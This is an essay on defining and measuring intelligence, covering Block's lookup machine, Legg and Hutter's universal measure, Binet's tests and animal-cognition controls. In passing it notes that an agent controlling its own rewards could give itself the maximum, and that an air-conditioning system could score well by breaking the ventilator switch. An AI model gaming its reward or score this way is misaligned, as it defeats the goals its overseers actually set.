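His reply succeeds, but it calls the four marks symptoms of intelligence, and a symptom is usually different from the condition it indicates. Someone who accepts the reply can therefore use behaviour to find intelligent systems and still agree with Block that intelligence itself is something else. A supporter of a strict definition such as Fogel's can't use this reply.

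The same reply would not work for the thermostat, which is neither contrived nor rare.

### Limits on resources

A third reply adds a condition to the definition. Daniel Dennett proposed to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that avoiding such an explosion is the task of intelligence. In Choi's example, each extra word multiplies the length of the list by 10,000.

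Block has three answers. The first is that this condition concerns the internal process, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism. He is right that the definition would no longer be purely behavioural. But someone who adopts a limit on resources concedes less than he implies, because the limit doesn't specify how the system must work inside. A rule that a system must fit on a planet excludes the list but allows people, octopuses and computers to solve problems in whatever way they can.

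Block's second answer is a dilemma. If a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since human brains may also use methods that would become hopeless on longer tasks. If it only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of the lookup machine may qualify. A specific limit on size avoids this problem, because people are below it and a list of 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations is above it. Block also imagines a hybrid that combines a few stored trees with tricks like ELIZA's, which might stay below the limit. But if a small collection of tricks produced sensible replies to everything, it would be much less obvious that the machine was unintelligent.

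Finally, Block calls the condition ad hoc and expects other counterexamples to appear. His own counterexample is a computer that predicts what a person would say by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. He thinks this computer isn't intelligent, though it may keep replying for years without a combinatorial explosion. The example is less persuasive than the list, because nobody thought of the computer's replies in advance and it does an enormous amount of computation to find each one. Block admits that his argument for it is incomplete. It is also doubtful that the condition is ad hoc, since Wang included limited time and memory in his definition on the grounds that every real system has to cope with them.

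A limit only separates systems that are small enough from those that aren't. Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI, suggested instead measuring intelligence as goal achievement divided by the resources used. Block's machine then scores almost zero, because it achieves only what a human can and would need more resources than the universe contains.

Dividing achievement by resources used can rank a thermostat above a person. Suppose a thermostat succeeds at one task in a thousand and a person at 900. If the thermostat's rule takes 100 bits of memory and the person's brain takes 10¹⁴, the thermostat achieves about a billion times as much per bit. If the resource is energy instead, and the thermostat runs on 1 watt and the person on 100, the person achieves nine times as much per watt. The ranking therefore depends on which resource is counted. Very low resource use can also make up for achieving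 almost nothing, so the ratio needs a minimum level of achievement to exclude the thermostat, and this brings back the threshold view.

### Outputs per bit

Choi offers a more exact ratio, called intelligence density:

density = log₂(number of independent outputs) ÷ description length in bits

A system's description length is the size of the program and data that specify it. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other more briefly. Without this condition, a random-number program could score highly by producing endless digits, each of which follows from the one before.

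Choi's main example is multiplication. A table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or 700 bits. A table for all numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, or 70,000 bits at the same size per entry. Long multiplication uses only the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying and so on, for a total of about 800 bits however long the numbers are.

| System | Description length | log₂ of outputs | Density |
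|---|---|---|---|
| Table for one-digit numbers | 700 bits | 6.6 | 0.009 |
| Table for numbers below 100 | 70,000 bits | 13.3 | 0.0002 |
| Long multiplication, one digit | 800 bits | 6.6 | 0.008 |
| Long multiplication, two digits | 800 bits | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Long multiplication, 100 digits | 800 bits | 664 | 0.83 |

Choi gives 0.00005 for the larger table, but 13.3 divided by 70,000 is about 0.0002. (The largest product, 9,801, needs 14 bits rather than 7, and using 14 bits for every entry would halve the density to about 0.0001.) The correction doesn't affect the conclusion. For single digits, the table is slightly denser than the method, but for two digits the method is nearly ninety times as dense as the table, and the difference keeps growing with more digits.

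Choi gives more weight to how density grows than to its value at any one domain size. A system *knows* a domain if its density rises without limit as the domain grows, which happens when a description of fixed length covers more and more cases. A lookup table only memorises, because its length grows with the number of answers. A list of 10⁴⁰⁰ replies has a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, so this measure gives Block's machine a very low score, as Block would want.

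The measure requires looking inside the system. An electronic circuit that adds 64-bit numbers gives the same answers for those numbers as a general addition program, but Choi says that only the program knows addition, since a circuit for numbers twice as long needs twice as many parts. An external test could also expose the circuit, which would fail on a problem too long for it to have stored. Block's machine would not fail such a test within its hour, so the measure can expose it only through the length of its description.

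Choi doesn't discuss thermostats, and the measure gives no clear answer about them. Two of Choi's other examples suggest different scores:

- A logic gate has two independent outputs and a description of about 4 bits, so its density is 0.25. An on/off thermostat also has two outputs. If its set point and rule take 20 bits, its density is 0.05, which is higher than long multiplication achieves on numbers of up to about six digits.
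- A river scores about zero, because its flow down a slope of 30 degrees nearly determines its flow down a slope of 31. The same is true of a heater whose output is always 0.9 times the gap between 20 degrees and the room's temperature.

The second thermostat can even qualify as knowing its domain. Suppose it is digital and its thermometer reports more and more decimal places. The rule stays the same length while the number of different outputs grows tenfold with each added digit, much as it does in multiplication. Choi could reply that a real thermometer provides only a few reliable digits, so the domain doesn't grow. But then whether the thermostat qualifies depends on its thermometer, even though its rule for responding to the room is the same either way.

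A bigger difficulty is that density does not measure whether the outputs are correct or serve a goal. If a programmer put a minus sign in front of the thermostat's rule, so that it cooled a cold room, its density would hardly change. Choi accepts this and says that a system can generalise powerfully and be wrong. He also concedes that a truly random source technically meets the criterion, and uses correctness to exclude it. The measure therefore works best as a supplement to the behavioural definition, to distinguish a method from a list once another test has shown that the behaviour is appropriate.

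### Prediction and benefit

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) defines intelligence in terms of prediction. Prediction alone isn't enough, because a weather forecasting system would then be intelligent, and two people who both foresaw rain would be equally intelligent even if only one took an umbrella. Chen's *Extended Predictive Hypothesis* therefore defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction".

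The benefit must come from an action the system chose because of its prediction. Suppose two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the olive presses and later rents them out at a profit. Their predictions are equally good, but the second person gains more and so is more intelligent on this account. Chen divides the ability to gain from a prediction into thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be.

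He also distinguishes *reactive* prediction, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck, from *spontaneous* prediction, which simulates actions and their consequences without a triggering stimulus. He suspects that plants and fungi lack spontaneous prediction.

Chen doesn't discuss Block's machine, but his definition seems to exclude it, because looking up a reply involves no prediction of the reply's effects. It also excludes the ordinary thermostat, which responds to gaps that already exist. The heater with a weather forecast is harder to exclude, because it predicts the room's temperature and acts on the prediction. It acts for the householder's benefit, but Chen allows that action for the sake of others, such as working hard for one's family, can be intelligent if the system itself values the result. This raises the old question about goals again, because it is unclear whether a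 heater values a warm room or only has instructions to produce one.

Chen concludes that commercial AI agents don't yet count as intelligent, because they don't predict spontaneously or gain any benefit of their own. The second reason would exclude any machine that worked entirely for its owner, however capable. This is a strange result for a definition that Chen designed to compare people and machines fairly.

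The definition is also hard to apply to animals. A jay benefits from hiding food where it will be hungry tomorrow, but the experiments haven't shown whether the jay predicts anything. Chen's proposed tests avoid this problem by requiring the system to state its prediction, but they work only for systems that can answer. In a simulated world, a laundry robot would have to say when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in, and the experimenter would then measure how wet the clothes were.

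### Useful internal structure

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, starts from the observation that crystals and hurricanes maintain order without being intelligent. He thinks that what they lack is *useful* internal structure, meaning information inside the system that helps it to predict and control the things that matter to its survival or goals. He proposes to measure it as

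useful structure = I(M; Z | H)

Here M is the system's internal state, Z is the part of the future that matters, and H is the raw record of what the system has sensed and done. The formula measures, in bits, how much information M adds about Z beyond what H already provides.

Djordjevic compares three agents in a small calculation. Each sees two random bits, but only the first determines the correct action. After eight rounds of training, one agent has stored only the relevant bit, one has memorised all four combinations, and one has stored only the irrelevant bit. He estimates how many bits each agent has to erase while learning, because erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. He also measures each agent's average success in 1,000 simulated environments with one to four irrelevant bits, and calls this average adaptive reach.

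| Agent | Useful structure | Bits erased | Useful bits per erasure | Correct in training | Adaptive reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 bit | 16 | 0.063 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Memorises every case | 1 bit | 24 | 0.042 | 100% | 0.54 |
| Memorises noise | 0 bits | 16 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 |

The first two agents behave identically in training. Djordjevic takes the example to show that useful structure and adaptive reach together identify the agent that learned the rule. But the first two agents have the same useful structure, and adaptive reach, which depends only on behaviour, separates all three agents by itself. The efficiency figures also separate them, but those figures depend on the assumption that a table erases three bits a round and a simpler memory erases two. So the example mostly supports testing systems in new circumstances. Unlike the second agent, Block's machine has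 a table with no gaps for such a test to find.

The formula gives a thermostat's running total zero useful structure, even though the running total is the part that brings the room to 20 degrees. The total is the sum of past gaps, so anyone with a complete record of those gaps could work it out, and it adds nothing to H. The self-tuning thermostat's estimate of heat loss also adds nothing if H includes the winter in which the thermostat learned it, but it can add something if H begins this morning. Djordjevic says that a controller that merely reacts would have low adaptive reach anyway, since it copes only within a narrow niche. He expects useful structure to be a better predictor than size of how well systems adapt, but he presents this as a test for future work.

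### The case for a closed box

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, argue instead that intelligence should be testable from outside, so that nobody can dismiss a capable machine just because it doesn't think as humans do. They suggest that a theory of how fish swim isn't the right tool for studying submarines. They compare judging intelligence to black-box software testing, in which the tester supplies inputs and checks the outputs without seeing the code, so knowledge of the design can't influence the choice of tests. White-box testing, where the tester sees everything, is useful for finding out why something failed.

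Even so, they don't call every successful system intelligent. They accept that a simple control system is an agent, because it has a goal and makes decisions to reach it, but they deny that being an agent implies intelligence. They also say a lookup table can be perfectly skilled at a task without being intelligent in any other way. In their view, intelligence combines at least learning, knowledge and reasoning.

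A tester can exclude an ordinary lookup table without opening the box, by teaching the system something new and seeing whether it improves. The definition also requires planning to be timely, because a system with unlimited time could find the best plan by trying everything. A tester can time the answers from outside. The description of reasoning is harder to apply without opening the box, because it refers to an internal model of the world. A tester would have to infer this model from the system's answers, as Richens and colleagues did with their agents.

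Block's machine would pass the test for learning if the search were fast enough, so it remains a counterexample to the black-box view for anyone who wants a strict definition. Testers can safely ignore it when they use a black-box test, because such a machine can't exist.

A more ordinary limitation of real tests is that they cover only a small sample of what a system might do. Examining the inner process can therefore help even someone who cares only about behaviour. For example, an engineer who reads a thermostat's code can tell straight away whether it will learn the new heat loss when a window starts to leak.

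## Which environments count when intelligence is scored across many?

The result of a test depends on which situations the tester includes and how much each counts. Legg and Hutter's formal measure includes every environment that a computer could simulate and weights each one by a fixed rule. The measure gives a number for what their informal definition describes, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It would also give the liberal view the scale it lacked, since even a thermostat would have a score.

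### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

- π is the agent. The formula takes account only of how likely it is to choose each action after any history of observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, which determines how likely each observation and reward is, given what has happened so far.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. The rewards in any one environment can never add up to more than 1.
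- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means that the products of weight and reward are added up over all computable environments.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins over and over, and the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses 1 is right half the time, so V is 0.5. If they are heavily biased, an agent that notices the bias can do better.

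The formula has no separate symbol for goals. An agent with one built-in goal could pursue only that goal, so Legg and Hutter have the environment send a reward signal, like the food experimenters give to rats. The agent always aims to collect as much reward as it can, but different environments reward different things. In one, the agent has to win at chess, and in another it has to find its way out of a maze. One of their examples, which would suit a thermostat, gives a reward of 1 for "warm", 0.3 for "hot" and 0 for "cold".

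The limit of 1 on total reward replaces a discount factor. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 per step looks only about 20 steps ahead, and any such fixed horizon is too short for some task. With the limit, each environment can spread its rewards over time in its own way.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 as the next number. Under their weighting, an agent that prefers simple explanations does well on average.

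A complex environment can be easy, for example if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter still base the weights on complexity, because Occam's razor applies to explanations of the whole environment, including parts that don't affect the reward.

Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because finding K requires checking whether any shorter program describes the same environment. Some programs run for ever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so a researcher can find a short program but can't, in general, be sure it is the shortest. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence, which is also useful even though no finite set of tests can prove a sequence is random.

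### A toy case with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments: a room to heat, a card game and a maze. A narrow controller, such as a thermostat, earns the full reward in the room and nothing elsewhere. A broad learner earns 0.6 in the room, because it loses some reward while learning, and 0.9 in each of the others. The table gives the length of each environment's shortest program in two programming languages. (Real programs would be much longer.)

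| Environment | Bits in language A | Weight | Bits in language B | Weight | Narrow controller earns | Broad learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 3 | 0.125 | 6 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Card game | 5 | 0.031 | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Maze | 8 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.063 | 0 | 0.9 |

In language A, the thermostat, a narrow controller, scores 0.125. The broad learner scores 0.075 for the room, 0.028 for the card game and 0.004 for the maze, or about 0.107 in total. The thermostat scores higher even though it fails completely in two of the three environments. In language B, the thermostat scores only about 0.016 and the broad learner scores 0.178.

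The systems and environments are the same in both cases. Language A might have a built-in command for comparing a measurement with a target, which makes the room easy to describe, while language B has commands for cards and corridors. The narrow controller scores higher when the room has more than about 69 per cent of the total weight. The room has 78 per cent in language A and 8 per cent in language B, so the controller scores higher only in language A.

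The real sum has infinitely many terms, so an example with three environments can illustrate the point but doesn't show that an actual thermostat would outscore an actual learner in any ordinary language. Legg and Hutter expect narrow systems to score badly. They argue that Deep Blue would score below a very simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. That seems right for most languages, but it assumes that the language doesn't make chess unusually easy to describe.

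### How much can the language matter?

A general-purpose language can run programs written in any other, given a translator, so changing the language adds at most the length of the translator to K. A translator of 100 bits hardly matters for a description millions of bits long.

Small differences in length have a large effect on the weights, because each extra bit halves a weight. In the toy case, no length changes by more than 4 bits, yet the room goes from 32 times the maze's weight to a quarter of it. A difference of 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of language can alter the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the languages were simple.

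Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each one by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it relies on calculations that no computer can complete. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same language as AIXI.

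Leike and Hutter showed that somebody could choose a language to make AIXI fail:

1. Find out which action AIXI takes first. Suppose it is "left".
2. Describe an environment that pays nothing for ever if the agent starts with "left", and the maximum for ever if it starts with anything else.
3. Choose a language in which this environment has 99 per cent of the weight. All other environments share the remaining 1 per cent, so the language is still general-purpose.
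4. In this language AIXI scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

They also changed the language that AIXI uses. Suppose this language gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain rule, but permanently stops giving rewards once the agent breaks it. AIXI will then follow the rule unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, because a single experiment might end all future reward. If the rule is a bad one, AIXI scores close to the minimum on a measure that uses an ordinary language. If the measure uses the distorted language too, any rule that a computer can follow can be made to score close to the maximum, including "do nothing".

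If agents have a fixed lifespan, there is even a language in which they all get the same score. It scrambles their actions with a random key, so no action is better than any other during that lifespan.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They acknowledge that their languages are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One approach was to find a stable average over all languages, based on how easily they simulate each other, but no such average exists. Another is to allow only languages with short translators to and from a reference language, but somebody then has to choose the reference language.

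A limit on translator length might not exclude much either. Suppose a language makes AIXI follow a rule unless it expects a reward below 0.001. By Leike and Hutter's formula, this language needs only about 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translator in the other direction must describe the rule, but a rule such as "do nothing" is short.

Their paper also proves that a lookup table, like Block's machine with a reply to everything, can score as close to the maximum as anyone likes if it lists what AIXI would do for enough of its first steps. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of result, since they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, provided that it succeeds.

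### Approximating the measure

These proofs show that bad languages exist, but not that an ordinary choice of language is bad. Legg and Veness (2011) had already tried an ordinary choice in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values.

Legg and Veness avoid having to find K by generating programs at random, bit by bit, so a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). Simple environments therefore appear more often, and a plain average of the agent's rewards already includes the weighting. Because some programs never stop, Legg and Veness discard any that need more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. About 90 per cent of programs finish in time. One bit in each program determines whether to swap rewards and penalties, so an agent that acts at random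 scores zero on average.

They tested most agents on 10,000 programs. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the scores came out in the order they expected. The random agent scored lowest. Next came an agent that tracks the average reward of each action but ignores what it observes, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. An approximation of AIXI scored highest. In shorter trials it lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. So the ranking depends on the length of the trials as well as on the language.

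The order stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or the layout of the tape. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because all the variants were closely related versions of one language. Legg and Veness call the dependence on language "perhaps the most worrying potential problem" with the measure. They also tested no specialised systems, such as Deep Blue or a thermostat, for which the toy case suggests the language matters most.

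They explain how choosing a different language might change the weight each environment gets. A language like Lisp, which is built around lists, would give more weight to environments with a list structure, while one like Prolog would favour those with logical rules. Simple languages in general favour small abstract puzzles, like those in some IQ tests.

Another way to limit the problem is to choose questions whose answers hardly depend on the language. In the C-Test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, people or programs continue sequences of letters, such as a, d, g, j. According to Legg and Hutter, each question has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the test less sensitive to the choice of language. But the test does not measure exploration, because nothing the agent does affects what it sees next.

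Legg and Veness also describe a test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people and programs acted in environments with only three, six or nine states and random connections between them. People did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that the random patterns suited algorithms better than humans. The result is hard to interpret as a finding about human intelligence, but it shows how much the choice of environments can favour one kind of system.

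### Weighting by the world a system will meet

People deal with solid objects and other people, and rarely with randomly generated programs. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex language could resemble the real world, so that each challenge would count roughly as much as it does in life.

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, defines pragmatic general intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to a given probability for each goal and each environment. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, had presented his approach as a way to avoid both too much mathematical generality and too much focus on humans. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, justify the approach on the grounds that any real system has limited resources. They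 therefore expect a system's structure to reflect the tasks and environments it was made for, as well as general principles of learning.

The 2014 book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* illustrates what the universal weighting misses by remarking that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving system starts with a great deal of knowledge about roads, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

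In the toy case, a householder who cares mainly about heating might give the room 90 per cent of the weight and the other two environments 5 per cent each. The narrow controller then scores 0.9 and the broad learner 0.63. Someone who wants a household robot might give the room 20 per cent and the others 40 per cent each, in which case the narrow controller scores 0.2 and the broad learner 0.84.

Both choices are sensible, but the householder's gives the thermostat a higher intelligence score than a system that can do three jobs. Goertzel therefore adds a separate measure of how general an agent is. This helps, but it means success weighted by real environments isn't enough on its own. He also proposes a version that divides success by the computing resources used, which could favour thermostats for the same reasons as Muehlhauser's ratio.

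Weighting by real environments also gives little credit for dealing with surprises. A situation nobody expects gets almost no weight, yet people often judge flexibility by how a system copes with such situations. The flatworms that grew barium-tolerant heads would get almost no credit for it, since they never encounter barium in the wild.

### Adding up unlike rewards

Even with agreed weights, rewards from different environments may not be comparable. Legg and Hutter's sum treats a reward of 0.5 as equal in every environment, but no agent can expect more than 0.5 in the game with two fair coins, while 0.5 might be a poor result in a simple maze.

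Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, warns that for this reason an average over different tasks may make no sense. He proposes setting a tolerance for each task and accepting any solution within it. The task's difficulty is then the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find and verify an acceptable solution.

As a rough example, suppose a search tries programs from shortest to longest. If the first acceptable program is 10 bits long, the search has to try about 2¹⁰ programs. If each takes 8 steps to check, the search takes about 2¹³ steps, so the difficulty is 13. If chance affects the results and each program needs four trials, the difficulty rises to 15.

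Difficulty in this sense depends on how good the solution has to be. The simple thermostat from the earlier sections holds the room at 17 degrees when it is −10 outside. That is acceptable with a tolerance of 3 degrees, but with a tolerance of half a degree the search has to continue until it finds something like the running total. The environment and its complexity are the same in both cases. Hernández-Orallo's measure also assigns a low difficulty to the elaborate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

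A tester could use such difficulties to report how often a system succeeds at each level, instead of giving a single total. This would show whether a high score came from many easy tasks or a few hard ones. Someone would still have to choose the tolerances. In the toy case, the broad learner succeeds in all three environments if the minimum reward is 0.5, but fails in the room if it is 0.8. The length of a solution also depends on the choice of programming language, as the length of an environment does.

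### Systems whose goals form as they act

All these measures need somebody to fix the goals before the test begins. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that this leaves out an important part of intelligence. In their view, general intelligence starts with forming or identifying the problems to solve. They also object that the agent-environment framework takes the boundary between agent and environment for granted, although in nature boundaries develop gradually.

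Their objection is strongest when several agents interact. For example, two neighbours chatting over a fence might end up planning a shared garden that neither had thought of before. A tester who rewarded them for carrying out the plan would not be measuring how they came up with it, and a tester who set the reward in advance would need to think of the garden before they did. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that a "universal goal" covering every possibility would be absurd, because any action that served one part of it would work against another.

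They propose to study *open-ended intelligence*, a process in which agents, their goals and the distinctions they draw between things all take shape together. But they admit that the concept "can never be spoken of clearly", and they don't offer a way to score it. Without a standard of success, it is hard to tell a system that develops worthwhile goals from one whose goals just drift.

Letting the system set the standard doesn't solve this. Legg and Hutter concede that, strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, and that this interpretation is built into humans, as when we feel pain on touching something hot. But if an agent had complete control of its rewards, it could give itself the maximum all the time. In his earlier book *Structure of Intelligence* (1993), Goertzel considers systems that develop their own standard of appropriate behaviour, and asks what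 it would mean to do so intelligently. He concludes that a value judgement is unavoidable at some level. Weinbaum and Veitas are right that fixed goals leave something out, but measuring what they leave out requires another standard.

### Is any weighting neutral?

Weighting all environments equally, the obvious neutral choice, is impossible when there are infinitely many, because equal positive weights would add up to infinity. It wouldn't be useful with finitely many either. For example, if all eight sequences of three coin tosses are weighted equally, each possible pair of first tosses is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another. Every way of predicting the third toss is therefore right exactly half the time, so learning from the first two doesn't help.

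This is a small case of a "No Free Lunch" theorem. Legg and Hutter report that some critics have used such a theorem to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. They reply that the theorem doesn't apply because they don't weight environments equally. The reply is correct, but this means their measure can distinguish good learners from bad ones only because it favours some environments over others.

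Another option is to drop the weights and rank one agent above another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this rule never ranks any agent above another when all computable environments count, because wherever two agents first act differently, some environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. The rule therefore can't rank even AIXI above an agent that does nothing.

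So no weighting is neutral, and agents can't be ranked without one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this explicit by treating the weights as a parameter of the measure, so each choice of weights defines a different measure of intelligence.

A comparison can still be informative if it gives the same result under most of the weightings that people have reason to use. In the toy case, the broad learner beats the thermostat as long as heating has less than about 69 per cent of the weight. Most people who want to compare systems in general would give heating far less weight, whichever programming language they prefer.

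## How do behavioural outcomes decide which tasks are used?

Nobody can run a system through every computable environment, so a tester has to choose a few dozen or a few hundred tasks and needs a reason for choosing those. One approach is to start from an outcome that matters outside the test, such as whether a child copes at school, and look for tasks where success makes a difference to it. The method has five steps:

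1. Name the outcome that matters.
2. Find situations in which doing well or badly affects that outcome.
3. Add controls, which are versions of a task that a simple strategy would fail.
4. Try the tasks on systems whose abilities are already fairly clear, and check that the results separate them as expected.
5. Drop or change the tasks that don't work, and repeat.

To illustrate the later steps, suppose the outcome is a warm room, and a heater from the earlier sections passes a task if it keeps the room within half a degree of 20.

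| Task | Simple controller | Running total | Self-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady mild weather, 16 degrees outside | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Steady frost, 0 degrees outside | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Second cold spell after a window starts to leak | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Reversed wiring | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two middle tasks rank the heaters as we would expect from how they work. The first and last tasks don't separate them. Even a heater jammed at 0.4 units would pass the first task, because the house loses exactly that much heat in mild weather. A tester can control for this by changing the weather and checking whether the heating changes too. The last task is too hard for all three heaters, but a tester who expected to test something like Ashby's homeostat would keep it.

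The outcome to measure can be hard to specify. In the white paper *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, Meystel and colleagues (2000) discuss an air-conditioning system that has to keep people comfortable. Comfort depends on temperature, humidity and the time, but the engineers may not know how. They suggest that the system could learn this by observing how often the occupant turns a ventilator on or off. A tester could use the same count to score the system, but a system that broke the ventilator switch would then score well even if the occupant was uncomfortable.

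### Binet's schoolchildren

The French psychologist Alfred Binet began with a practical outcome, which was whether children benefited from ordinary schooling. In 1904 the French government set up a commission on children who did not, and Binet, a member, wanted a way to identify them. In 1905 he and the physician Théodore Simon published thirty short tasks, arranged by difficulty. The easiest was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and one of the hardest was to explain the difference between two abstract words.

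Binet and Simon wanted to distinguish children who learned slowly from those who had been badly taught, so they mostly avoided tasks that needed reading or writing. They also asked the child to point to the "patapoum", a nonsense word, in a picture to catch children who pointed at something whenever an adult asked.

In 1908 Binet and Simon regrouped the tasks in their intelligence test by age, using results from about two hundred children. They assigned each task to the age at which most children could do it. The 1911 revision dropped some tasks that depended too much on schooling.

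Binet thought good judgement was central to intelligence, but his tasks had to work whether or not he was right. If ten-year-olds were no better at a task than seven-year-olds, it was useless to him, however much judgement it seemed to require.

The method still doesn't prove that the tasks measure intelligence. Schools also reward sitting still and pleasing the teacher, so a test of obedience would predict success at school to some extent. A different outcome would lead to different tasks. If Binet had worked in the Kenyan village described earlier and wanted to know which children would stay healthy, he might have tested their knowledge of herbs.

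### Ruling out the simple strategy

Researchers who study animals have had the most practice with controls, partly because of Clever Hans, a horse who performed in Berlin in the early 1900s and seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans usually got them wrong. He had been watching the questioner, who unconsciously relaxed when the taps reached the right number.

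In the trap tube, a more elaborate example, food lies inside a transparent horizontal tube, and the animal can push it out with a stick. A hole in the middle leads to a trap, so the animal has to push from the correct end. In *Lack of Comprehension of Cause-Effect Relations in Tool-Using Capuchin Monkeys*, Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) gave this task to four capuchins, and one learned to do it reliably. She might have understood that food falls into holes, or she might have learned to put the stick into whichever end was farther from the food.

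To find out, Visalberghi and Limongelli turned the tube upside down, so that the trap was above the food and could no longer catch it. The monkey went on pushing from the far end, so they concluded that she was following the simple rule.

This conclusion may be too strong. Silva, Page and Silva (2005), in *Methodological-Conceptual Problems in the Study of Chimpanzees' Folk Physics*, found that adult humans also tended to avoid the harmless trap. People presumably know that food doesn't fall upwards, but they have no reason to give up the old habit when the tube is upside down, because they lose no food by keeping it. A better control makes the habit lead to lost food. Later experimenters did this with tubes that had two traps, only one of which worked, so an animal that avoided the wrong one lost its food. The fourth step also matters because the first control looked convincing until somebody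 tried it on humans, whose understanding was not in doubt.

*Animal-AI*, a project that began with a competition in 2019, adapted such tests for machines. The system controls a simulated animal in a small arena with walls, ramps and boxes. It sees the arena through a camera image, gets a reward for touching green or yellow balls, which represent food, and loses reward for touching red ones. Entrants could practise with all these objects and knew the ten categories of test, but they did not see the 900 tests themselves, 90 in each category. Some tests only required the animal to fetch visible food. Others came from experiments on animals, such as going round a transparent barrier, remembering food that had rolled out of sight, or using an object as a tool.

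A program that always moved towards green would pass many of the easy tests, but it would get stuck at the transparent barrier and have nothing to follow once the food went behind a wall. The best entries passed fewer than half of the tests.

Voudouris and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, gave some of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 of the competing programs. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children did much better at detours, at working out by elimination where food must be, and at remembering hidden food. Both groups did badly at using tools.

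The comparison suggests that the controls worked, because the programs kept up with the children only where a simple strategy was enough. The poor tool-use results are harder to interpret. Children of that age use tools every day, so the results may reflect how hard it is to push a box with a keyboard. The programs also date from 2019, so their failures are weak evidence of what later systems could do.

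### Is the choice of tasks circular?

Millar (1971) makes a more general objection to choosing tasks in this way in *On Defining the Intelligence of Behaviour and Machines*. Millar thought that studying "intellectual tasks" was little help in avoiding a definition of intelligence, because the criteria for picking out such tasks are either subjective and centred on humans or based on intelligence itself.

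Suppose a tester chooses chess because it seems to need intelligence. When a machine wins, the tester calls it intelligent, but this conclusion depends on the assumption that chess needs intelligence. If the tester instead chooses chess because clever people are good at it, the test measures how much the machine resembles clever people.

Starting from an outcome avoids part of this problem, since Binet could find out who was failing at school without a theory of intelligence. But he then had no obvious reason to say that his tasks measured intelligence and not just readiness for school. Millar suggested treating intelligence as the performance of the highest mechanism in a machine for selecting and controlling tasks, but accepted that somebody would still have to specify the machine's aims.

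The best reply is that researchers can use the concept of intelligence to correct their choice of tasks, and use results from those tasks to correct the concept. Something similar happened with temperature. People originally judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, but later trusted thermometers over touch and used them to improve their crude idea of heat. For example, a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes.

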